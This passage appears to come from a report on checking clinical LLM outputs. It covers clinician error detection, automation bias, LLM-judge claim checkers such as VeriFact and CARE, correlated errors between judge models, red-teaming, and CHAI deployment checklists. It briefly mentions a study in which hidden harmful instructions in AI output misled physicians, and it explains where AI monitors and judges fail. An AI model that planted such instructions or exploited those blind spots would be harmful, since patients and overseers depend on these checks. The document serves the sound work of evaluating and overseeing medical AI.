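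Neither the mammogram study nor the pathology studies used LLM text, but the source of the errors differed between the mammogram study and the lung trial. Researchers chose the errors in the mammogram study, where the suggested ratings were wrong in 30% of the later cases. The errors in the lung trial were the model's own, and some may have been easy for a pathologist to see. A hospital should therefore measure detection with errors that its own tool has made, because errors that researchers invent may be harder or easier to spot.

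*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites evidence that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify. Verifying one line of a chart summary may mean searching through three years of notes, while a pathologist can look at a slide again in seconds.

### How many errors get through

Let e be the share of outputs that contain a serious error and d the share of those errors that reviewers catch. The share of outputs that still contain an error after review is:

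uncaught errors = e(1 − d)

Suppose 2% of a tool's drafts contain a serious error and reviewers catch one third of them, as the doctors in the portal simulation did. Then about 1.3% of drafts (0.02 × 0.67) go out with a serious error. A clinic that sends 1,000 replies a week would send about 13 faulty ones.

The formula also gives the detection rate a hospital needs. If the hospital will accept one uncaught serious error per 1,000 outputs and the tool makes ten, reviewers must catch nine of them. If reviewers catch only a third of serious errors, the tool can make no more than 1.5 per 1,000 outputs to stay within the same limit.

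e and d are unlikely to be independent, because people tend to miss things they rarely see. A tool with a tenth of the errors may therefore lead to more than a tenth of the harm. The blogger Voss describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, published in *Nature* in 2005, in which trained observers searched images for a target. They missed about 7% of targets when these were common and 30% or more when they were rare, even when the researchers had warned them about the effect. Attention also fades with time. In a 1948 experiment that Voss recounts, detection fell by 10–15% within the first half hour of a two-hour watch.

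These were visual tasks, and reading a clinical note is different. Still, Biro and colleagues suspect a similar effect in their own results, since most of their drafts were fine and the doctors may have become less vigilant as they worked through them. Invented figures for 1,000 drafts show what this could mean:

| Tool | Drafts with an error | Detection rate | Caught | Uncaught | Drafts read per error caught |
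|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 100 | 70% | 70 | 30 | 14 |
| Better version, equally alert reviewers | 10 | 70% | 7 | 3 | 143 |
| Better version, less alert reviewers | 10 | 40% | 4 | 6 | 250 |

The better version is still much safer than the first. Even if reviewers caught nothing, only ten faulty drafts would get through, compared with 30 before. However, uncaught errors fall to a fifth of their earlier number instead of a tenth, and at one minute per draft, a clinician now reads for more than four hours to catch one error. Few people can stay alert through that, and a sensible clinician may well decide that the time is better used with patients.

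A single detection rate also hides differences between types of error. Reviewers might catch 80% of wrong doses but only 20% of omissions. If the tool makes five times as many omissions as wrong doses, the overall detection rate is 30%, and training reviewers to look harder at doses will barely change it. Each type of error needs its own e and d, and the total is the sum of the uncaught errors of each type.

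A hospital can measure the detection rate, d, before release by planting errors in drafts about invented patients. If 30 clinicians each review 20 drafts containing two errors in total, the group has 60 chances to catch an error. Catching 36 would give a detection rate of 60%. The margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way, or somewhat more because each clinician contributes two results. Clinicians should use the normal screen and work at their normal pace during the test. Even so, two errors in 20 drafts is probably far above the tool's real error rate, so clinicians may catch a smaller share of errors in daily use.

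### Do links to the source help?

Links to source documents make checking faster. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes a tool that summarises heart failure patients' records and links key details to the original documents. In a pilot study, physicians who relied on the summaries often finished their chart review faster, with no loss of accuracy. However, the physicians who chose to rely on the summaries may have differed from the others.

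It is less clear whether links help clinicians reject wrong answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, a retrieval tool, with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. For each of 16 multiple-choice questions, physicians first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

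The physicians' judgement of the sources was closely related to what they did next:

| Physician's view of the sources | Adopted correct advice after a wrong first answer | Kept a correct first answer against wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians almost always kept their own answer when they saw no support for a wrong one, but they gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a source supported the wrong one.

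Those physicians were being reasonable, because support is a useful signal. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most raters saw support and 65.8% of the time when they didn't. But the same figures imply that CORA gave 24 wrong answers, 11 of which had a source that most raters considered supportive. Rejecting every answer without support would have caught only 13 of the 24 wrong answers, and would also have rejected 25 correct ones.

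The last column of the table rests on only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the support at random. A physician who already finds an answer convincing may rate its source more generously, which could explain part of the association. Because every physician saw sources, the study can't show whether CORA is safer with them than without them. It was also a best case in one respect, because the physicians had to judge each source. In a busy clinic, many people will see a citation and never open it.

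Links are still useful, and probably more so if they open at the exact sentence and show the text around it. A passage can seem to support a dose until the reader sees that it refers to children.

### Other ways to improve review

Highlighting uncertain statements could direct clinicians' attention to the ones that need checking. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in a randomised trial. The registry entry by Lahore University of Management Sciences lists a planned enrolment of 50 and describes two nudges, information about the model's baseline accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. However, a model can be confident and wrong, and a high-confidence label on a wrong answer might make physicians even less likely to catch the error. A fair test has to count the correct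 advice that physicians reject as well as the wrong advice they accept.

An LLM can write a persuasive explanation for almost anything. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that written explanations of the AI's reasoning don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

The timing of the advice may matter more. In experiments on endocrinology cases, *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found that physicians rarely switched from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one, and that wrong suggestions influenced them most when they appeared early and with little help in interpreting them. For diagnostic advice, the software can ask clinicians to record their own diagnosis before it shows the model's. This makes little sense for a drafted letter, which is meant to save them from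 writing a first version. As a simpler check, the software could show the patient's message alone and ask whether it's urgent before showing the draft. That might have helped in the cases of the blood clot and the sick child.

The experiments above didn't test forced edits, second readers or sampling audits, so the case for these rests mainly on reasoning. A forced edit stops the clinician from signing until they have changed or confirmed something. Accepting any edit achieves little, since the clinician can add a comma and move on. It's more useful to leave a critical field blank, such as the dose of a blood thinner, and have the clinician fill it in from the chart.

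If two readers work independently, the rate of uncaught errors falls to e(1 − d₁)(1 − d₂), where e is the tool's error rate and d₁ and d₂ are the readers' detection rates. If each reader catches 40% of errors, 36% get through, compared with 60% for one reader. But two people who trust the same fluent draft will tend to miss the same errors, and each may check less carefully because the other is also checking. The second reader should therefore work from the source and, where possible, not know the first reader's conclusions. This roughly doubles the work of review, so it suits a small number of high-risk outputs, such as chemotherapy summaries. Software can also act as an extra reader, but it has its own weaknesses.

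In a sampling audit, staff check a random selection of signed outputs against the source. The audit estimates e(1 − d) in real work, which no simulation can do, but it doesn't protect patients whose notes are outside the sample. The sample has to be fairly large. If 0.6% of signed notes contain a serious error, an audit of 100 notes has only a 45% chance of finding one or more, while an audit of 500 has a 95% chance. If staff keep the original draft with the signed version, auditors can also see which errors the clinician corrected and estimate the detection rate.

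### How much can a hospital rely on human review?

The best evidence that clinicians can catch a tool's errors comes from radiology. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026) describes a study of more than 32,000 scans in which radiologists overrode an AI tool in about 2% of cases. They were right in nearly nine out of ten of those, and the tool alone would have missed hundreds of confirmed blood clots. But these figures count only cases in which the radiologist disagreed with the tool, so they can't show how many of its errors radiologists accepted. Radiologists also examine the scan themselves, whereas someone reviewing a chart summary may see only the summary.

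Evidence from an LLM tool is also reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which a chatbot prepared information before the consultation. The researchers found no systematic differences between notes by doctors who had this help and notes by doctors who didn't. They consider this compelling evidence that the doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's content. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but a handful of copied errors would not make the two sets of notes look different.

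Critics of human oversight mostly accept that clinicians catch some errors, but object to treating that as sufficient. In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, published in *JAMA*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argued that vigilance is unreliable because people are prone to err, and suggested designs to support it. According to a summary by HIFA (2026), a health information network, a June 2026 viewpoint in *The Lancet* by Abulibdeh and colleagues argues that review often becomes cursory approval under time pressure, making oversight symbolic. Price, whose argument appears in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), adds that rushed care leaves the least room for careful review in poorly funded settings. These settings may also have the fewest staff to test a tool before release.

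The experiments support the critics on the main point. In the portal simulation, most doctors missed each error, and in the study with hidden harmful instructions, most physicians who made a harmful decision noticed nothing unusual about the AI. But removing the reviewer would make things worse in nearly every case, because a reviewer who catches only a third of the errors still stops those. Clusmann and colleagues consider human oversight essential in their *Nature* review. According to EKFZ for Digital Health, they also want hospitals to set up local teams to oversee how staff use AI, which would keep the whole burden from falling on individual clinicians.

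A clinician who signs a draft is responsible for it, whether or not they had a fair chance of finding the error. Before a hospital relies on that signature, it should know how often clinicians catch the errors that matter most. If doctors catch only a third of the drafted replies that miss an emergency, it is safer to route messages with possible emergency symptoms to a nurse without a draft.

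## Can software check the output first?

Software can check every draft in full, and its performance doesn't decline over a long shift. It can mark doubtful statements before the draft reaches the clinician for review. For notes and summaries, the main method is claim checking, which compares each statement with the patient's record.

### Checking one claim at a time

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a claim checker that a Stanford team developed. The checker first splits the text under review into claims, which can be whole sentences or atomic claims (short statements of one fact). An LLM splits the notes in the EHR in the same way, and software stores the resulting facts in a searchable index with the date and type of note.

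For each claim, the system retrieves up to 50 of the most relevant facts. An LLM judge compares the claim with those facts, labels it, and writes a reason for the label. The label is "supported" if the record backs the claim, "not supported" if the record contradicts it or backs only part of it, and "not addressed" if the record doesn't mention it. In one example, a summary gave worsening septic shock as the reason for putting a patient on a breathing tube, but the nursing notes gave a planned procedure, so the judge chose "not supported".

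For each label, the hospital then has to decide whether the software should block the output, flag the claim for a clinician or let the text pass.

An invented case shows what the method catches. A man goes home after pneumonia, and his record contains three facts that his family doctor needs. An X-ray showed pneumonia in the right lung. The hospital stopped ramipril, a blood pressure medicine, because his kidney function had fallen. The radiologist recommended a repeat X-ray in six weeks to rule out a tumour behind the infection. The model writes: "The patient had right-sided pneumonia. He should continue ramipril."

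| Direction of the check | Item | What the software finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary to record | Right-sided pneumonia | X-ray report | Supported |
| Summary to record | Continue ramipril | Note stopping ramipril | Contradiction |
| Record to summary | Right-sided pneumonia | Same statement | Covered |
| Record to summary | Ramipril stopped | Opposite statement | Contradiction |
| Record to summary | Repeat X-ray in six weeks | Nothing | Omission |

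A checker that only looks for support in the record for each claim in the summary flags the ramipril sentence. Once a clinician corrects that sentence, every claim is supported and the summary passes. The repeat X-ray is still missing, because the summary contains no claim about it to check. VeriFact also checks only the claims in the summary, and Chung and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't address omissions.

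### VeriFact against clinicians

The researchers tested VeriFact on accounts of hospital stays for 100 patients, with one account by a clinician and one by an LLM for each patient. These gave 13,290 claims. Twenty-five clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling them, with three clinicians per claim, and the majority label became the reference. The results for the LLM's accounts were:

| Unit | VeriFact's best agreement with the reference | Clinicians' agreement with each other |
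|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 92.7% | 84.7% |
| Atomic claims | 88.8% | 88.5% |

The paper's abstract compares VeriFact's 92.7%, measured on sentences, with the clinicians' 88.5%, measured on atomic claims. On atomic claims alone, VeriFact and the clinicians were level. Even that comparison somewhat favours VeriFact, because it was scored against a majority label, which contains less random error than the single colleague's opinion used to score each clinician. VeriFact's figures are also the best of 72 settings, all tried on the same data. The weakest setting retrieved five facts per claim and reached only 60.6% on atomic claims, so poor retrieval can make the results unreliable even when the model judging the claims is good.

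Overall agreement is also a poor measure of how many errors VeriFact catches, since most claims in the LLM's accounts were supported. The clinicians' labels, which serve as the reference, are unreliable for the rest. Where at least one clinician called an atomic claim "not supported", agreement among the three clinicians was only 34%.

For accounts written by clinicians, agreement on atomic claims was 79.2%, even after the researchers merged the two negative labels. Those clinicians knew things that weren't in the available notes. A hospital should therefore run the check before a clinician edits the draft, or it will wrongly flag correct details added from the bedside. Like any check against the source, it will also miss old errors that staff have copied from note to note.

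### Looking for omissions

Asking an LLM judge whether anything is missing doesn't work well. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested eight judge designs on clinical notes drafted from consultations. Each judge scored a flawed and a clean version of the same note. When the flaw was added or altered text, the judges gave the flawed note the lower score in 79–94% of pairs. When the flaw was an omission, they did so in 50–63% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%. Voting and better prompts didn't solve the problem. Detection improved when the software first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note.

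Someone or something has to choose the facts on that list, because most sentences in a chart don't belong in a summary. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), clinicians wrote the list and a panel of LLMs checked whether each fact appeared. The panel's verdicts agreed closely with those of seven physicians. This method suits a reference set, but clinicians can't write a list for every new patient.

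Lin (2026), in *OmitEHR*, trained a model on summaries that clinicians wrote before LLMs were common. The model learns which sentences clinicians tend to include and flags similar ones missing from a new summary. Each check takes under 20 seconds and costs $0.03 to $0.13. However, a model trained this way may also fail to flag whatever clinicians habitually leave out.

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, check in both directions and let the hospital set the risk it will accept. An LLM judge scores how well the source supports each summary sentence, and the software flags sentences below a threshold. To choose the threshold, the software uses n documents with known errors and requires that

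(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where k is the number of those documents with at least one unsupported sentence that gets no flag, and α is the accepted risk. With 350 documents and an α of 15%, k can be at most 51. About one summary in seven could therefore still contain an unsupported sentence without a flag. A lower α reduces that share but produces more flags.

At this setting, CARE flagged 88% of the unsupported sentences that clinicians found in 46 documents. Omissions were harder to detect. To meet the target, the software had to show the reviewer 29% of the source sentences for short consultation notes and 66% for discharge summaries. For discharge summaries, that is about 236 sentences per patient, which is nearly as much work as reading the chart.

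### Fixed rules

Some errors don't need an LLM to find them, because ordinary software can compare the draft with structured data in the EHR.

| Rule | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Dose limit | Block more than 4 g of paracetamol a day for an adult | Misses a total spread over two products |
| Allergy conflict | Block a penicillin if the patient has a recorded penicillin allergy | Misses an unlisted brand name, or blocks advice to avoid penicillin |
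| Required escalation phrase | A reply about chest pain must tell the patient to call emergency services | Accepts "no need to call emergency services" |

These rules are much more reliable if the model puts the drug, dose and frequency in separate fields, because the software then doesn't have to extract them from prose. The rules should treat missing data as a separate outcome, so that an empty allergy list raises a flag instead of letting the draft pass.

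Rules need testing too. In *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) argue that safety filters and similar components are hidden judges because they determine which clinical content gets through. None of the 49 studies they reviewed had audited such a component. As with refusals, the tests should include harmless drafts as well as faulty ones.

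### Block, flag or abstain

Blocking the output works well for a definite conflict, such as a penicillin for an allergic patient, but poorly when a judge model flags one sentence as possibly wrong. Even if a checker wrongly flags only 2% of correct claims, a summary of 30 correct claims has a 45% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.98³⁰).

Abstention means withholding an answer or statement when the evidence for it is weak. Bedi and colleagues tested abstention on whole summaries. To meet the risk target, it rejected 28–84% of them, including many with no unsupported sentences. Flagging individual sentences met the same target by marking 8–24% of them, and clinicians kept the rest of the draft.

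Software can also abstain on a single claim by replacing it with "not found in the record". It should search again first, because when VeriFact retrieved more facts, its labels often changed, usually for the better. Deleting the claim without a trace is risky. In the pneumonia case, deleting the ramipril sentence would remove the contradiction but leave the family doctor with no information about the medicine.

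### How often do LLM judges agree with clinicians?

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies and compared results from those that reported agreement with human experts:

| Measure | Studies compared | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 13 | 66–96% | 83% |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation between scores | 13 | 0.40–0.94 | 0.69 |

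Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose clinicians consider 95 of 100 claims supported, and a judge labels all 100 supported. Observed and chance agreement are both 95%, so kappa is zero. The judge has caught none of the five errors. A hospital should therefore ask what share of errors the judge caught and what share of correct claims it flagged.

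Agreement between LLM judges and human experts depends heavily on the task. Li, Akhtar and colleagues put it at 0.82–0.93 for structured documentation and 0.47–0.71 for complex reasoning, using a mixture of measures. A low score can reflect disagreement among clinicians rather than a bad judge. On one benchmark, agreement was 0.47 between a panel of LLMs and clinicians, and 0.43 among the clinicians. But many judges have had little testing. Thirteen of the 49 studies involved no human experts, and the others involved a median of three.

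*A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of what an AI judge can miss. Red teaming means testing a system with difficult or hostile cases. The researchers gave 690 clinical scenarios to 11 models, and GPT-5 graded the answers. People then checked 760 of them, about 10%, including all the high-risk ones.

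Most of their corrections concerned safety-critical cases such as suicidal thoughts, chest pain and drug interactions. GPT-5 tended to overrate answers whose sympathetic wording hid a missing safety step. It also missed some cases in which a model changed its recommendation for no clinical reason after the patient's demographic details changed.

This fits the finding that judges are poor at noticing omissions, such as a missing safety step. A required-phrase rule might have caught some of these answers. The study doesn't report how many grades the reviewers changed, and most of the answers they reviewed weren't chosen at random, so it doesn't establish an error rate for GPT-5 as a judge. GPT-5 was also one of the 11 models it graded, and it ranked second. All the researchers work for John Snow Labs, a company that sells medical AI software.

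### Why two checks may not be twice as safe

If a model misreads an abbreviation in a note, an LLM judge trained on similar text may make the same mistake and label the claim as supported. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that LLM judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because the judges accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. The overrating was strongest for models from the judge's own provider or family.

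VeriFact used the same Llama model to write the summaries and to judge them. If the model made the same error in both tasks, the study counted it against VeriFact, because it compared the model's judgments with clinicians' labels. A hospital that lets one model grade another without clinicians lacks this check, and the two models will appear to agree when they make the same error.

Li, Akhtar and colleagues recommend choosing a judge from a different model family. That's sensible, but it may not help much. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as judges of general, non-clinical answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. If two judges each have an error rate p, and their errors have a correlation ρ, then

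P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two judges are each wrong on 8% of items and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.64% of items. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both will be wrong on about 4.8%. The second judge then catches about 40% of the first judge's errors, compared with 92% if the errors were independent.

Voting has the same weakness. In an example from Li, Akhtar and colleagues, three judges each have an error rate of 15%. The majority would be wrong 6.1% of the time if the errors were independent, and 11.4% with a correlation of 0.6. (The review prints 5.7% for independent judges, which leaves out the cases where all three are wrong.)

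Adding weaker judges makes a panel more independent but not necessarily more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small open ones, the average correlation between judges fell to 0.19. On the same test set, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even a different kind of judge model made errors that correlated with those of LLM judges.

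A second check probably adds more if it uses different information than the first. A fixed rule that uses the allergy list won't be affected by the wording of a note, and a nurse who has met the patient may know something that isn't in any document.

### Predicting which answers users will reject

Software can also direct attention to answers likely to be rated poorly before the LLM writes them. Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, studied an LLM tool inside the EHR of an academic medical centre, where users could rate each answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained a simple statistical model to predict a thumbs down from the question, the user's profession and department, and the LLM in use.

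They tested it on 427 later questions over 4.5 months. Users had rejected the answers to 168 of them. The area under the ROC curve was 0.719, which means the model gave a question with a rejected answer a higher risk score than one with an accepted answer about 72% of the time.

| Setting | Rejected answers caught | Accepted answers flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, for withholding answers | 22 of 168 | 3 of 259 |
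| Balanced | 138 of 168 | 125 of 259 |
| Broad, for extra checks | 167 of 168 | 248 of 259 |

The strict setting is usually right but misses 87% of rejections. The broad setting catches nearly all of them, but it flags 97% of questions, so a hospital could just as well check every answer. The balanced setting is the most useful for deciding which answers get an extra check, although it would still flag almost half of the answers that users accepted.

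Users may reject an answer that is correct. In cardiology, physicians rejected nine of ten answers and nurse practitioners rejected one of 40, perhaps because the physicians expected more detail. Users may also accept a fluent answer that is wrong. They rated only 1.6% of the 74,729 interactions, and the users who gave ratings may not be typical. The model can help a hospital find groups that the tool serves badly, but it can't show that an answer is safe.

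### Screening or replacing review?

CARE flagged 88% of unsupported sentences, while the doctors in the portal simulation caught only a third of the faulty drafts. This is a reasonable argument for replacing human review, but the tasks and errors were different, and a flag doesn't correct anything. Without a clinician, the software would have to block the summary, rewrite the sentence with a model that may repeat the original mistake, or leave the sentence in. It would also need to find omissions in long records without showing someone most of the chart, which CARE couldn't do.

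The evidence for directing a clinician's attention is better, but still early. Bedi and colleagues had three clinicians complete 75 reviews, about half of them with CARE's flags. Clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions without the flags, while clinicians and software together found 79.0% in reviews that took no longer. The flags alone covered 56.7%, so if clinicians and software had missed omissions independently, they would have found about 78.5% together. They seem to have missed largely different omissions, which is much more encouraging than the results for pairs of LLM judges.

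Finding more omissions didn't clearly lead to better summaries. In an automated comparison, editing reduced omissions by similar amounts with and without the flags, and clinicians corrected flagged and unflagged unsupported sentences at similar rates. The study was small, and no clinician scored the final text.

The developers of these systems mostly intend them for this supporting role. According to CAP Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude for Healthcare*, VeriFact's developers concluded that it can help clinicians verify a draft before it enters the record. Li, Li and colleagues see LLM judges as assistants that handle routine assessment and pass uncertain or high-stakes cases to experts. There is little experience with live use. Only one of the 49 studies in the other review reached production.

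For now, a hospital can justify using software to screen drafts, enforce a few fixed rules and compare versions of a tool on its reference set, provided that clinicians have checked a sample of the software's verdicts. Before relying on flags in daily work, the hospital should have clinicians review drafts with and without flags and count the errors left in the signed text. The test should include faulty drafts that the software fails to flag, because clinicians may read an unflagged draft less carefully than one the software never checked.

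## What do the existing checklists ask for?

Prompts, permissions, software checks and clinician review all let some errors through, so a hospital must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A deployment checklist lists the evidence the hospital should have before deciding. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) has published several checklists since 2024, first for health AI in general and then for particular uses. According to Healthcare Dive, CHAI's network has more than 3,000 organisations, including health systems, technology startups and patient groups.

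### Checklists for research papers

Some well-known checklists cover how to report LLM studies rather than how to control deployment. TRIPOD-LLM lists what researchers should report when they publish a study, including the data, training and evaluation. DEAL (Development, Evaluation and Assessment of LLMs) is also a reporting checklist. A paper can satisfy every item and still describe a dangerous tool. If researchers find a wrong dose in one in ten discharge summaries, a complete paper gives that rate, but a reporting checklist doesn't set a maximum.

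These checklists still help a hospital read a supplier's study. If the study leaves out the model version or how the researchers chose the cases, the hospital can't tell whether the results apply to the product on offer. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* for discharge summaries lists TRIPOD-LLM among the methods CHAI acknowledges, not those it recommends.

### The staged checklist of 2024

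CHAI's *Responsible AI Checklist (RAIC) for Health AI* (2024) covers tools ranging from risk scores to chatbots. It turns the advice in CHAI's *Responsible AI Guide* (2024) into yes/no questions about usefulness, fairness, safety, transparency, and privacy and security. Both came out as drafts in June 2024. Working groups proposed the points, and CHAI kept those that at least half of survey respondents rated extremely important, or that members agreed were extremely important after further discussion.

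The checklist has four checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Timing | What the team has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Before design or purchase | A defined problem, and a reason to use AI for it |
| One | Before a small pilot | Readiness for use in real care |
| Two | Between the pilot and full deployment | Good results from the pilot, and preparation for wider risks |
| Three | After full deployment, then at intervals | Working arrangements for monitoring and updates |

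At each of the last three checkpoints, a reporter gathers evidence from people such as data engineers, security staff and clinicians. The reporter writes a short explanation for each question and files the supporting documents. A reviewer, who can be an executive or an outside expert, then marks each criterion as met, partly met, not met or not applicable.

In CHAI's worked example, the reporter writes that emergency admissions fell after a hospital introduced a tool, but that Black patients had more admissions than other patients at the same risk threshold. The reviewer marks the criterion as partly met and asks which threshold the team chose and why. Someone completing the form without a reviewer might have reported only the overall improvement.

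Under CHAI, the reviewer weighs the evidence and makes a "go" or "no-go" decision rather than treating the result as a pass or a fail. This suits a checklist for very different products, but two reviewers could reach opposite decisions from the same file. Counting the yes answers wouldn't solve that, because a yes sometimes indicates a problem, as it does for the question of whether the choice of pilot population could disproportionately exclude a demographic group.

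Checkpoint two has 56 criteria, and several match controls that an LLM tool needs. The organisation should record each change to the AI environment, with an owner and a description. It should log inputs and outputs without collecting more data than necessary. Training and screen design should address automation bias, and the risk assessment should measure it if possible, for example by checking whether users can detect a wrong output. The organisation should also have a plan for withdrawing the tool after a serious incident.

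None of the 56 criteria mentions prompts, retrieval, hallucinations or prompt injection. A team releasing a chart summariser therefore has to work out how the general wording applies to its tool. For example, an edit to the system prompt is clearly a change to the AI environment, but the form has no reminder to record it.

CHAI classifies risk from I to IV, using a scheme from international medical device regulators. The class depends on how serious the patient's condition is and how clinicians will use the information. A tool that only informs clinical management is in class I, or class II if the condition is critical. Most chart summarisers would probably fall into one of these low classes, even though a wrong dose in a summary can do serious harm. The reviewer should therefore also ask what would happen if a clinician acted on the tool's worst plausible error.

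### Marks for RAG decision support

In December 2025, CHAI (2025) released guides and testing frameworks for four uses, including clinical decision support and retrieving information from the EHR. More than 100 experts contributed. Each framework lists measures, with the timing, the organisation responsible and sometimes a benchmark for each.

CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* for decision support is about RAG tools that answer clinical questions from a curated medical collection and show their references. It has ten items:

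| Measure | Timing | Responsible | Suggested mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with guidelines, and accuracy of citations | Before release | Both | At least 90% agreement with specialty guidelines, 100% verifiable citations, under 5% hallucinations in reference-linked outputs |
| Accuracy by race, gender, age and similar attributes | Before release | Both | None |
| Detection of problems such as drug interactions | Before and after | Both | No number |
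| Hallucination rate and response time | Before and after | Both | "Near-zero" hallucinations, and faster than human review |
| Error rates across patient groups | Before and after | Both | None |
| Change in performance at a new hospital | Before and after | Both | A difference of no more than 5–10% |
| Stress and adversarial tests | Before and after | Implementer | None |
| Time to complete a task | After release | Implementer | None |
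| Clinicians' ratings of correctness, completeness and harm | After release | Both | None |
| Overrides for safety reasons | After release | Both | None, but track the trend |

Only two of the ten items set numerical thresholds, and a hospital has to define their terms before using them. At a 90% agreement rate, one answer in ten differs from the guideline. The difference could be a minor point about follow-up or a dangerous dose, so serious disagreements need a stricter limit. The hospital also has to specify which guideline to use. If its antibiotic policy deliberately departs from national guidance, a tool that correctly follows the local policy will score lower against the national one.

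The citation standard is the strictest. CHAI's description of the measure requires both that the source exists and that the attribution is correct, so testers should count an irrelevant citation as a failure.

The hallucination mark is the hardest to interpret because CHAI doesn't say whether the 5% refers to answers or to individual claims. Suppose 4% of claims are hallucinated and each answer contains ten claims. If the errors are independent, about a third of answers contain at least one (1 − 0.96¹⁰), so the tool meets the mark only if testers count claims. Neither rate meets the framework's other hallucination item, which suggests a rate near zero. In a small test, a tool can also reach any of these marks by luck.

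CHAI's timing for some checks is odd. It puts clinicians' ratings of correctness and harm after release, although a hospital can use the same method, which comes from Elsevier's evaluation of ClinicalKey AI, on a test version. It would be strange to wait until the tool is in use to check whether its answers could hurt someone. CHAI asks for agreement with guidelines only before release, but both the guidelines and the model will change, so this needs checking after release too.

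Override rates can mislead a hospital that looks at them alone, because they include only the problems that clinicians notice. Suppose 2% of answers contain a serious error and clinicians catch a third of those, so they override about 0.7% of answers. If they become less careful and catch only a sixth, overrides fall by half, which looks like an improvement, but uncaught errors rise from 1.3% to 1.7% of answers. Planting known errors from time to time would show whether the tool has improved or clinicians are missing more errors.

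The work group's leaders included staff of three suppliers of clinical reference products (Elsevier, Wolters Kluwer and EBSCO), as well as MedStar Health and the Mayo Clinic. CHAI's *Use Case Work Groups* page lists a much wider membership, with many hospitals and the federal agency AHRQ. Suppliers know a lot about how these tools fail, but they also have an interest in thresholds their own products can meet. Agreement within such a group makes 90% a reasonable starting point for discussion, but doesn't show that 90% is safe.

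### Charts and discharge summaries

CHAI has nine items for tools that retrieve information from the EHR. Many concern converting free text into structured data, such as extracting a drug's name, dose and frequency from a note. Published F1 scores for converting such data into standard formats range from about 0.71 to 0.99. Coded medication fields tend to score higher than dose timing, so a hospital should ask for a separate score for each field.

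On missing data, CHAI asks developers to check before release whether hospitals measure some groups of patients less often than others. A retrieval tool can only find what staff recorded, so a patient with sparse records will get a thin summary even if the tool works perfectly. A prompt can't supply the missing data, but the summary could state when staff last took a measurement.

For written summaries, the framework uses PDSQI-9, a questionnaire people use to rate an LLM's summary on nine aspects of quality. The framework's metric is how closely the raters agree, but they could agree perfectly that the summaries are poor. An implementer therefore needs the ratings as well as the agreement between raters. CHAI suggests no minimum for either, and gives firm numbers only for repeatability.

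The discharge summary framework deals more directly with content. CHAI recommends DocLens, a method that compares the facts in the model's summary with those in an expert's summary. DocLens measures completeness, conciseness and whether the source supports each statement. The completeness score directly measures omissions. CHAI advises against older scores such as ROUGE and BLEU, which count overlapping words, because current models paraphrase the content.

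CHAI also asks developers to repeat the DocLens test 25 times, but its instructions mix two tests. One phrase refers to generating several summaries, which would measure how much the model's summaries vary, while another refers to scoring the same summary 25 times, which would measure how much the LLM judge's scores vary. Developers who report "25 runs" should say which test they ran.

The framework's security section includes attack tests for privacy leaks, a written account of which attacks are in scope and why, and a simple least-privilege check that compares the data a supplier can access with the data the task needs. The post-deployment half of the framework has headings but no methods. CHAI warns that its frameworks will have blanks and invites others to fill them. That's reasonable for a public working document, as long as hospitals don't take a blank to mean that no check is needed.

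### Tools that take actions

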